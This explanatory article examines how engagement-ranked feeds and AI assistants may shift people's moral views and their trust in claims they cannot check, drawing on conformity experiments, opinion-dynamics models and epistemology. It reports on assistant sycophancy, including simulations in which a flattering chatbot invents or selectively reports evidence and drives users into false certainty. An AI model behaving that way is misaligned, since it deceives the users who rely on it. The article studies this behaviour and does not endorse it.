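# How recommendation systems and AI assistants shape moral views and belief in claims people cannot check

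## Feeds, assistants, moral views and claims that cannot be checked

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what that user will engage with. It produces a feed, the ordered list of posts or videos that a platform such as X, TikTok or Facebook shows. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model. It writes answers instead of passing on other people's posts. In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, as the Chinese news site DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

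Many of those users ask about right and wrong, or about matters they cannot check. Experiments can test whether the answers, or the posts in a feed, change what people think, but it helps to know first how each system determines what it shows.

### How a feed ranks content

X is a convenient example because the company publishes its ranking code, most fully in a release that PPC Land covered in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to the description that X supplies with the code, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the platform at large. A model then estimates the probability that this user will engage with each candidate in various ways, for instance by liking it or replying to it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and ranks the posts by the total:

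score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. When Twitter (now X) first released code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as half a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. Suppose a feed scores two posts using only likes and replies. A user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a photograph of a sunset and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.204. The same user has a 10 per cent chance of liking an angry post about a local politician and a 1 per cent chance of replying, so that post scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. The angry post ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the sunset. This result follows from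 the weight given to replies and does not require anyone at the company to prefer angry posts.

Those figures are historical, since platforms often change their weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed this out. It also found a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", so users could to some extent steer their feeds away from posts they didn't want.

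The model also learns from what users do with the feed, which can keep its mistakes in place. If it underestimates someone's taste for a type of video, it rarely shows that type, the person has few chances to react, and the estimate stays wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that appears to have broken such a loop by accident. To encourage people to sleep more, a short-video platform boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen set of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that set rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an interest in celebrity content that the system had underestimated, and that the system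 then showed more of it. Because users were assigned at random, there is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain because it relies on platform logs, though it fits the lasting increase well.

A ranking rule with no moral content can still favour some values over others. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking by engagement favours short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. They let people set weights on values such as caring or achievement and re-ranked each person's X feed accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation between the new order and the engagement order was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is good evidence that the engagement order differs from the one people would choose when asked about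 their values, but it does not by itself establish that the engagement order changes anyone's values.

### How an assistant comes by its answers

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. First, they train a neural network on a vast amount of text, including books and websites, to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the network's internal numbers. A network that predicts well has learned grammar and facts, as well as the moral opinions that usually accompany certain topics in the text. The text doesn't represent humanity fairly, because some languages, countries and classes supply far more of it than others.

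A network at this stage continues a text more readily than it answers a question. In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. In its common form it assigns each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that a lead of one point means A wins about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant until its answers earn high numbers. The name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant, Constitutional AI, replaces part of the human rating with a model's ratings against a list of written principles.

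Training on human ratings can also give an assistant a slant that nobody intended. Raters have their own manners and politics, and if they slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree. This habit is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user more than the facts or merits warrant. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models still leaned towards Western values and left-of-centre beliefs after this kind of training. Some of the slant is deliberate, because whoever writes the principles or the instructions to raters is making choices about values, and sometimes says so openly.

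A feed adapts to each reader's reactions, so two neighbours may see opposite slants. An assistant's starting position comes mostly from text and ratings by other people, and it is much the same for every user until the conversation, or a stored memory of earlier ones, shifts it towards that user's views.

### Four things that might change

Suppose Maria discovers that a colleague has padded an expense claim, and she asks an assistant whether to report him. She may at first think that reporting him is wrong and afterwards think it is right. Researchers can measure this change in her moral judgement of one act with a single question.

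Her general moral inclination is the way she tends to judge moral questions across different situations. Some people tend to judge by rules, such as "do not lie" (deontological), and others by overall consequences (utilitarian). Researchers need her answers to many different cases to detect a shift in this inclination, because a person can take advice about one expense claim and still judge everything else as before.

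Maria might also keep her verdict but change her reasoning. At first she opposed reporting him because she was loyal to him; now she opposes it because the sum is small and the punishment would be harsh. A study that records only verdicts would not detect this change, which could affect her next decision if the sum is large.

Finally, Maria may change her mind about other people. If her feed fills with posts that sneer at informers, she may conclude that most of her colleagues would despise her for speaking up. A descriptive norm is what people in a group actually do or think, and a prescriptive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Psychologists call a mistaken belief about either one norm misperception. Such a belief can change how people act without changing their own moral views, so Maria may stay silent about an act she would like to report.

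### Whose consensus?

The worry that technology pushes people towards a moral consensus is hard to test until someone specifies which consensus. In a hypothetical country, 65 per cent of adults approve of assisted dying, but a user whose feed is full of opponents believes that only 35 per cent do. An assistant, asked about the issue by someone who has given no hint of a view, sets out both sides and declines to choose.

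Here, most people approve of assisted dying, but this user thinks most disapprove. The assistant is neutral unless the user steers it. If she grows more hostile to assisted dying, she moves towards the majority view she perceives and away from the real one. If she talks to the assistant and becomes undecided, she has moved towards its default position, but whether that brings her closer to her compatriots' views depends on where she started. It also matters which group's majority is used for comparison, since her town, her country and the world may well disagree.

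Convergence means that people's views become more similar after exposure to a system, and divergence means that they become less similar. Views can converge on a position that hardly anyone held beforehand.

### Three ways of being unable to check

An unverifiable claim is one that a particular person cannot check independently, for any of several reasons. No one alive can test the claim that consciousness continues after death. A forecast that a country will have a new government within five years cannot be tested yet but will be later, and meanwhile the forecaster's earlier predictions provide some record to judge by. A topologist can check a long proof in topology now, while a layperson can only find out whether topologists accept it.

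In the case of the proof, the layperson relies on another's word for a belief whose grounds they cannot assess, which is called epistemic dependence. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or distant history is learned this way, so dependence is not a sign of gullibility. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can check moral verdicts at all, but an experiment on moral advice does not need to settle that question.

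### Why people go along: Asch's lines

People also go along with others about things they can easily check. *Opinions and Social Pressure*, by the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), describes the classic demonstration. Seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. But in each group, all except one of the men were working for the experimenter, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 123 real subjects accepted the wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time.

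About a quarter of them never gave in, and nearly two-thirds of all answers under pressure were still correct. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues, with some justification, that psychologists usually leave out these results when they describe the research. Errors rose from 3.6 per cent of trials with one opponent to 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three, but larger groups added little. Unanimity mattered more than the number of opponents, since a single partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their former level.

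Asch's experiment also shows the difference between real and perceived consensus. People who judge the lines without group pressure agree on the correct answer. When his subjects yielded, they were following a perceived consensus that he had manufactured.

In interviews, they gave different reasons for going along with the group. Some had concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some did not want to spoil the experiment, and others took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard named the two main forces in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure to meet others' expectations, whether to win approval or to avoid ridicule.

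They tried to separate the two with 101 students and a longer version of Asch's task that gave each subject 24 chances to follow the group into error. Subjects made an average of 7.08 such errors face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing buttons. The average rose to 12.47 when subjects in the same anonymous setup heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Seven of those fifteen students spoke of an obligation to the others.

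The errors students still made behind the partitions seem to reflect mostly informational influence, but not entirely, because some students had not understood that they were anonymous. Separating the two influences is still difficult. Researchers often compare people who answer publicly with people who answer privately while the rest of the group speaks aloud, and *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that this unusual arrangement may itself affect the answers.

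Two further results carry over to questions that people cannot check. Subjects followed the group somewhat more when the experimenters removed the lines and they had to judge from memory, so uncertainty made them easier to sway. Subjects in the anonymous booths who first wrote their own answer on paper averaged only 1.37 errors. Deutsch and Gerard added the untested qualification that someone who thinks a question is equally hard for everybody has little reason to trust the others' answers over his own. If so, a claim that people cannot check should sway them mainly when they believe the source knows something they do not.

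They wrote that a person whose judgement of two lines conflicts with that of a trusted measuring or computing machine may well change it, but that this could hardly count as normative influence except very indirectly. An assistant resembles that machine in some respects, but it also converses, praises and objects, so it may exert normative influence. A feed shows other people and their approval, so it can exert both normative and informational influence.

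### How to read the experiments

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 students in Bern. They used random assignment to decide which students earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer and which took part without that reward. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything else, so a later difference between them is very probably due to the money. The unpaid students were the control group, which goes without the treatment so that researchers can see what would have happened anyway.

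The unpaid students gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time and the paid students 25 per cent. That is a fall of 8 percentage points, or about 24 per cent in relative terms (8 divided by 33), and the larger figure tends to appear in headlines.

Franzen and Mader then asked yes-or-no political questions, with the planted students all giving the same answer. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of real subjects said so too, compared with 29 per cent when the group said no. Over five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. No subjects answered without a group, so the gap combines the effects of pressure towards yes and pressure towards no. The effect of pressure in one direction must on average be smaller. The real subjects also answered in front of the group, so their private opinions may not have changed.

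Many studies use rating scales instead, and scales differ. To compare them, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD, usually pooled from both groups. Suppose a control group rates an act 60 out of 100 for wrongness, a group that has read some advice rates it 64, and the SD is 20. Then d = (64 − 60) / 20 = 0.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the advice group rates the act as more wrong than 58 per cent of the control group do, compared with 50 per cent if the groups had the same average. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's d measures the size of an effect, not how sure researchers can be of it, so with tens of thousands of participants even a d of 0.02 can be statistically clear.

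Opinions can also change without changing the average. If the advice group had averaged 60, like the control group, but with an SD of 12 instead of 20, d would be zero, but people in the advice group would agree with one another much more than people in the control group did.

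## Models of how feeds and assistants could pull moral views together or apart

Researchers build a formal model by writing a few rules for how people change their minds and working out what follows from them. Small differences in the rules can determine whether views in the model come together or move apart. The rules may also be wrong, so a useful model yields predictions that an experiment could disprove.

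### Learning a false norm from a feed

People learn what their group approves of partly by noticing whom others admire and what makes them angry. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, propose that ranking algorithms exploit this habit. They call the information people are most inclined to learn from PRIME, short for prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional. In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady explains that the habit used to serve people well because successful people are worth copying, and because a community that notices who breaks its moral rules can punish them and keep cooperating. Engagement-based ranking shows people extra PRIME posts because they react to them, whether or not the posts are accurate or typical.

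Suppose one post in ten in a community expresses outrage, and ranking makes each of those posts three times as likely to appear as a calm one. The feed will show 30 outraged posts for every 90 calm ones, so outrage makes up a quarter of the total. A user who assumes the feed is a representative sample will think outrage is two and a half times as common as it is. If the outraged posts also collect many likes, she may conclude that her group approves of them. To fit in, she posts more angrily or judges offenders more harshly, and her posts then enter other people's feeds.

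This process would draw members of a political camp together around a harsher position than most of them held at first. It would also widen the perceived gap between camps and perhaps, in time, the actual gap.

The account assumes that ranking oversupplies such posts, that users don't allow for this, and that they adjust to the norm they perceive. It would be wrong if people with engagement-based feeds judged the norm as accurately as people with chronological feeds, or if they misjudged it but didn't change their posts or moral judgements. The chronological comparison matters because Brady has also found that Twitter users read more outrage into messages than the writers report feeling, which could inflate the perceived norm in any feed. Brady and others have since studied redesigned ranking algorithms. Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that these can curb the oversupply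 of such posts.

### A common adviser

An assistant can influence moral views without showing anyone what other people think. Suppose Ana rates the wrongness of an act at 2 out of 10 and Ben rates it at 8. Each then consults an assistant and moves 20 per cent of the way towards its answer.

| The assistant's answer | Ana hears | Ben hears | Ana's new view | Ben's new view | Gap (was 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
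| 6 for everyone | 6 | 6 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Halfway between 6 and the user's view | 4 | 7 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Two points beyond the user's leaning | 0 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

The new gap is 0.8 times the old gap plus 0.2 times the gap between the two answers, so the gap grows only if the answers are further apart than the two people's views. An assistant that repeated each person's view back would leave the gap at 6. Under this rule, views converge more slowly when the assistant partly agrees with the user, and they move apart only when it exaggerates the user's view.

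When the assistant answers 6 to everyone, people converge on its position, which may differ from the majority's. Suppose most of Ana's compatriots are at 3. After consulting the assistant ten times, Ana is at about 5.6 and Ben at about 6.2. They now nearly agree, but Ana has gone from one point away from the majority to about 2.6 points away.

The rule predicts that people with opposite leanings will move closer together if they receive the same answer. It also leaves out the possibility that users see through flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that chatting with a mildly sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap between people's choices. They offer a model in which users expect the slant and correct for it. If Ana hears 4 and knows that the assistant has averaged its own answer with her view of 2, she can work out that its unslanted answer is 6.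 The slant then matters only if it is stronger than she expects. She cannot correct for it if the assistant merely exaggerates whatever she believes, because its answer then contains no separate view to recover. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) takes the more pessimistic position that even a perfectly rational user is at risk from a chatbot that agrees too much.

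People may not move towards every answer they hear. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) studied a classic model by DeGroot in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their contacts' opinions. They proved that this rule can never polarize a population, however strongly people prefer contacts who resemble them. Polarization became possible when they added biased assimilation, the tendency to see mixed evidence as supporting one's existing view more than it does. Their simulated society then reached consensus, kept disagreeing or polarized, depending on the strength of the bias.

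With biased assimilation, people can move apart even when they see identical content. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reports a proof by Hazla and co-authors that a population with this bias will almost surely polarize in the long run if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. Ana and Ben could therefore read the same balanced answer and end up further apart, because each gives more credit to the half that fits their existing view.

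People also talk to each other between conversations with an assistant. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played the people. Over seven rounds, each simulated person rated a controversial statement on a five-point scale and exchanged ratings and brief reasons with a contact and, in most runs, with an assistant. Compared with runs without an assistant, the final average rating changed by 0.069 points in mixed groups and 0.123 points in like-minded groups when the assistant was neutral. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded groups drift towards extremes when left alone, and that neutral answers limit this drift. An assistant instructed to disagree and given a profile of the user changed the average in mixed groups by 0.211 points.

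These changes are small on a five-point scale. They are also averages of absolute differences, which cannot be negative, so chance variation between runs accounts for part of them. Grisold and Schneider present their conclusions as hypotheses, which is appropriate because a language model simulating a person may change its stated views more or less easily than a real person would.

### Assistants that learn from their users

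In the example of Ana and Ben, the assistant's position never changes, but developers retrain real assistants on text and ratings from people who may already have adopted an earlier version's views. This can create a feedback loop. The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied is good evidence that such loops exist in feeds, although it did not concern moral views.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback between people and AI assistants could entrench false beliefs. In its model, a group of people and one assistant try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, they each take a new, imprecise measurement. The assistant combines people's estimates with its own, and each person combines the assistant's estimate with their own. People treat the assistant as an independent source even though its estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same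 evidence twice.

The result depends on how much confidence survives a trip round this loop. The assistant gives each person's stated confidence a weight λ₁, and each person gives the assistant's a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Since the assistant adds up the confidence of N − 1 people, a round trip multiplies confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is 1 or less, new measurements eventually correct early errors and everyone reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence compounds while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for this to happen.

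The theorem does not give the size of the error. The weights might also shrink as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in too. Even where a moral question has no agreed true answer, the model can predict that people will become more alike and more confident than their evidence warrants.

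Qiu and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everybody's beliefs and the simulated people revised their own. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. In one case, it started near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale and finished around 0.9. Averaging everybody's beliefs evenly would have kept the group near the middle, so the way the model summarised and revised beliefs probably caused some of the shift.

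They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the loop operates, variety should decline, and the decline should steepen when a version with newer training data replaces an older one. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine. A stricter analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and accounted for differences between them. All six of its estimates pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

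Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The messages also reflect what people choose to ask an assistant about, and someone can ask about fewer moral topics without changing her mind about any of them. The drops are therefore weak evidence that moral views are converging. Qiu and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which would use a browser extension to alter the assistant's answers for randomly chosen users. If users' views became no more alike when the answers fed their beliefs back to them, that would count strongly against the hypothesis.

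Human variety may also be enough to prevent lock-in. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that language models conversing only with each other used a wider vocabulary while the range of meanings they expressed narrowed. This result may not hold when people take part, since they may keep adding ideas of their own.

### Whose views the loop favours

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, build on DeGroot's averaging rule, so their model society always reaches a consensus. They study how far this consensus is from the plain average of everyone's initial opinions. The society has a majority and a minority, and people talk mostly within their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are four times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone outside it. By their formulas,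 the majority's initial opinions then have 75 per cent of the influence on the consensus, although the majority is only 67 per cent of the population.

An assistant that learns from current opinions can make this distortion worse. With a majority of that size, it always does if more than 80 per cent of the weight in its training data falls on the majority. Extra weight on the minority can help, but in the case analysed, where people rely only lightly on the assistant, it helps only at moderate levels of segregation. Frequent retraining makes a good result harder because the assistant keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced. Specialised assistants do better in the model, improving the consensus on every topic if each learns about one topic from the group that knows it first-hand.

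These results hold only if people average opinions as DeGroot assumed. The model would be wrong about users of a shared assistant if they kept disagreeing indefinitely, and biased assimilation is a reason to think some would.

The loop could instead drive people apart if they use different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral in which political identity affects which assistant people choose, each assistant learns from its own users, and the resulting differences affect later choices. The paper cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

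To test whether assistants would then diverge, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models on synthetic feedback. One model in each pair received feedback from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic, and the other from an audience that was 90 per cent Republican. After training, the two models in each pair chose different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The lopsided audiences were a deliberate stress test, and under gentler training two of the pairs differed on less than 4 per cent of questions. In a smaller experiment, giving both models feedback from the whole population cut the difference from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent, so developers could largely prevent the split. Only a simulation supports the last step, in which differences between assistants affect which one people later choose. The spiral would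 not develop if people chose assistants mainly by price or quality.

### How moral AI could undermine its own demand

AI could also change a society's morals without persuading anyone. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model AI agents that act for people instead of advising them. Strangers meet in random pairs, and each side either cooperates or defects. In their numerical example, each side earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

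Selfish people care only about these points. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, as if it were worth 3 more points, and will cooperate if they expect at least half of strangers to do the same. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, they are too few to risk cooperating, so everyone defects and earns 1 point.

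Now suppose people can choose either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and each side sees the other's choice. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, and so cooperates too. Ao and Wu's formulas imply that 60 per cent of conditional cooperators would adopt the moral AI in equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching, and that cooperation would occur where there was none before.

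Selfish people can see the moral AI too, and they exploit it. They earn 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.16 for conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that the higher-earning type becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. Once it reaches one in six, nobody wants the moral AI and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at one in three.

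The outcome can change if people are allowed to refuse to deal with a stranger after seeing which AI the stranger uses. Suppose refusing gives a higher payoff than being exploited but a lower one than mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, and conditional cooperators keep their share of the population. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and none gives conditional cooperators an advantage. The model does not determine which equilibrium a society would reach.

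When refusal is impossible, the model predicts that selfish people will earn more than conditional cooperators once some of the cooperators adopt a moral AI. Equal earnings would count against the model, as would evidence that earnings have little effect on which dispositions spread. The assumption that earnings have a large effect seems more doubtful than the prediction about who earns more, because families and religions also pass on moral dispositions that do not raise earnings.

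### Direction and size

A formal model can show that an outcome is possible and which way views would move if its rules held. Observing that outcome does not confirm the rules, because other rules may produce it too. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) notes that a population can stay divided because people ignore those whose views differ too much from their own, or grow more divided because disagreement pushes people's views further apart, and that the results can look similar. The rules can also change the direction of an effect, as in earlier results cited by *Linking theory and empirics* (2021), where personalization increased polarization under some rules of opinion change and reduced it under others.

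In the model in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023), a recommendation system could greatly change individuals' opinions while the distribution of opinions in the population looked unchanged. If Ana moved from 2 to 8 on an opinion scale and Ben moved from 8 to 2, a survey that reported only the overall distribution would show no change. Researchers have to question the same people more than once to detect such movement.

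We cannot tell from the models how large any of these effects is in real life. In the example of the common adviser, Ana and Ben move 20 per cent of the way towards the assistant's answer, an arbitrary figure. If they moved 2 per cent of the way, the gap would still shrink, but only from 6 to 5.88, and a study would need a great many participants to detect the change.

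## When it is reasonable to accept what one cannot check

In the averaging models, people move partway towards any answer they hear, whether or not they have good reason to. Philosophers have asked when people do have good reason. Most were writing about human experts, but much of what they concluded also applies to AI assistants.

### Relying on experts without seeing their evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He probably could not have understood some of it, since he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that support relativity.

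Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim one cannot check. If a doctor has good reasons to believe something, and a patient has good reasons to think that the doctor has them, then the patient has good reasons to believe it too. The patient's reasons concern the doctor's training and inquiries, and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig defends this view by arguing that people in a complex society collectively know far more than any one of them could check. If only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

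Hardwig limits the argument to claims for which there is evidence, and the chain of trust has to end with someone who has that evidence. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When even the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement or admit that their choice rests on non-rational grounds.

When an AI assistant answers a question about smoking, it draws on text whose authors relied on medical researchers, so its answer is ultimately based on evidence. But it can write just as fluently about something nobody has investigated, and the user cannot tell the difference by reading the answer. She needs some other reason to think the assistant is reliable on that kind of question.

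### What a user can find out about an assistant

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks where a novice could find such reasons when two experts contradict each other. The novice could try to settle the issue herself or judge which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and his successors focused on how novices could judge the experts, because novices lack the training to settle the issue. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

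A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some sign that the first has greater expertise. He is warier of quickness and polish, since well-coached witnesses have both. An assistant's answers are quick and polished whether they are right or wrong, so these qualities give a user almost no reason to believe them.

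Published test scores serve as credentials for AI assistants. A user can look up how often a model answers medical exam questions correctly, which is useful evidence of its medical knowledge. A high score on a moral test is harder to interpret, because it measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Users of an assistant can easily learn that a company profits from their use of it and that training on human ratings can reward agreement. This gives them reason to be cautious in general, but they can't tell from it which answers are slanted.

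Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that novices do not. Users can build up a similar record for an assistant by seeing whether the programs it writes run, or whether a dishwasher starts again after they follow its advice. But a good record on such tasks is little evidence of whether the assistant is right that Maria should report her colleague.

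### Why five answers are not five witnesses

Agreement from other experts does not always give a novice more reason to believe a claim. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Suppose a user gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. She puts it to an assistant, and the assistant agrees. Her new odds should be

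old odds × (probability of agreement if the claim is true) / (probability of agreement if it is false).

If she thinks the assistant agrees twice as often with truths as with falsehoods, say with 80 per cent of truths and 40 per cent of falsehoods, one agreement doubles her odds to 2 to 9, which raises her belief from 10 to 18 per cent. If she asks five times and doubles her odds each time, they reach 32 to 9, and her belief rises to 78 per cent. But if the assistant agrees equally often with truths and falsehoods, her belief should stay at 10 per cent, however many times it agrees.

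Doubling five times is correct only if each answer is an independent test of the claim. Five strangers who had each investigated it separately would come close to this, but five answers from one assistant do not, because they all come from the same training, and whatever made the assistant agree wrongly the first time will probably do so again. In Goldman's analysis, a second opinion adds support only if the second person is more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. If the assistant just repeats its first answer, the other four answers add nothing, and the user's confidence should stay at 18 per cent. Another company's assistant may add something, though less than a separate investigation would if the two assistants were trained on much of the same text.

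Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Suppose an assistant agrees with 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. If a user thinks a claim is 10 per cent likely to be true, the assistant's agreement should raise her estimate to only about 10.5 per cent, whereas its disagreement should lower it to about 5 per cent.

### Can an ideal reasoner spiral?

These calculations assume that the user knows how readily the assistant agrees with falsehoods. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and co-authors simulate what can happen when the user does not know this. They wanted to explain real cases in which people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot.

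Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who starts out undecided about a claim, for example that vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulated world. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The assistant sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. She then revises her belief using Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99 per cent confidence that the claim was false.

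A user who assumed that the assistant was impartial almost never reached that point if it was. If it was sycophantic in every round, she reached it half the time, because its reports carried no information and the outcome depended on which opinion she happened to state first. Sycophancy in just 10 per cent of rounds raised the rate significantly. An assistant that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often, so the feedback between her opinion and the sycophantic assistant's replies caused some of the errors. Restricting the sycophantic assistant to accurate reports lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, since it could still choose which truths to mention.

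This user is ideal only in the sense that she reasons faultlessly, and she starts from a false belief about the assistant. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She became certain of the falsehood much less often than the first user did. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of rounds were sycophantic, she still became certain of it more often than with an impartial assistant. Above that level, she tended to notice the pattern and discount the replies. Accurate but selective reports misled her more often than invented ones, perhaps because the selection was harder to detect.

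If the informed user starts at 50 per cent confidence and her model of the assistant is correct, probability theory limits her chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The large failures in the simulations therefore come from a mistaken view of the assistant. Real users may well hold such a view, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny failure rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. Still, the limit suggests that accurate information about how often assistants flatter would help considerably.

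### Guessing a rule with a chatbot

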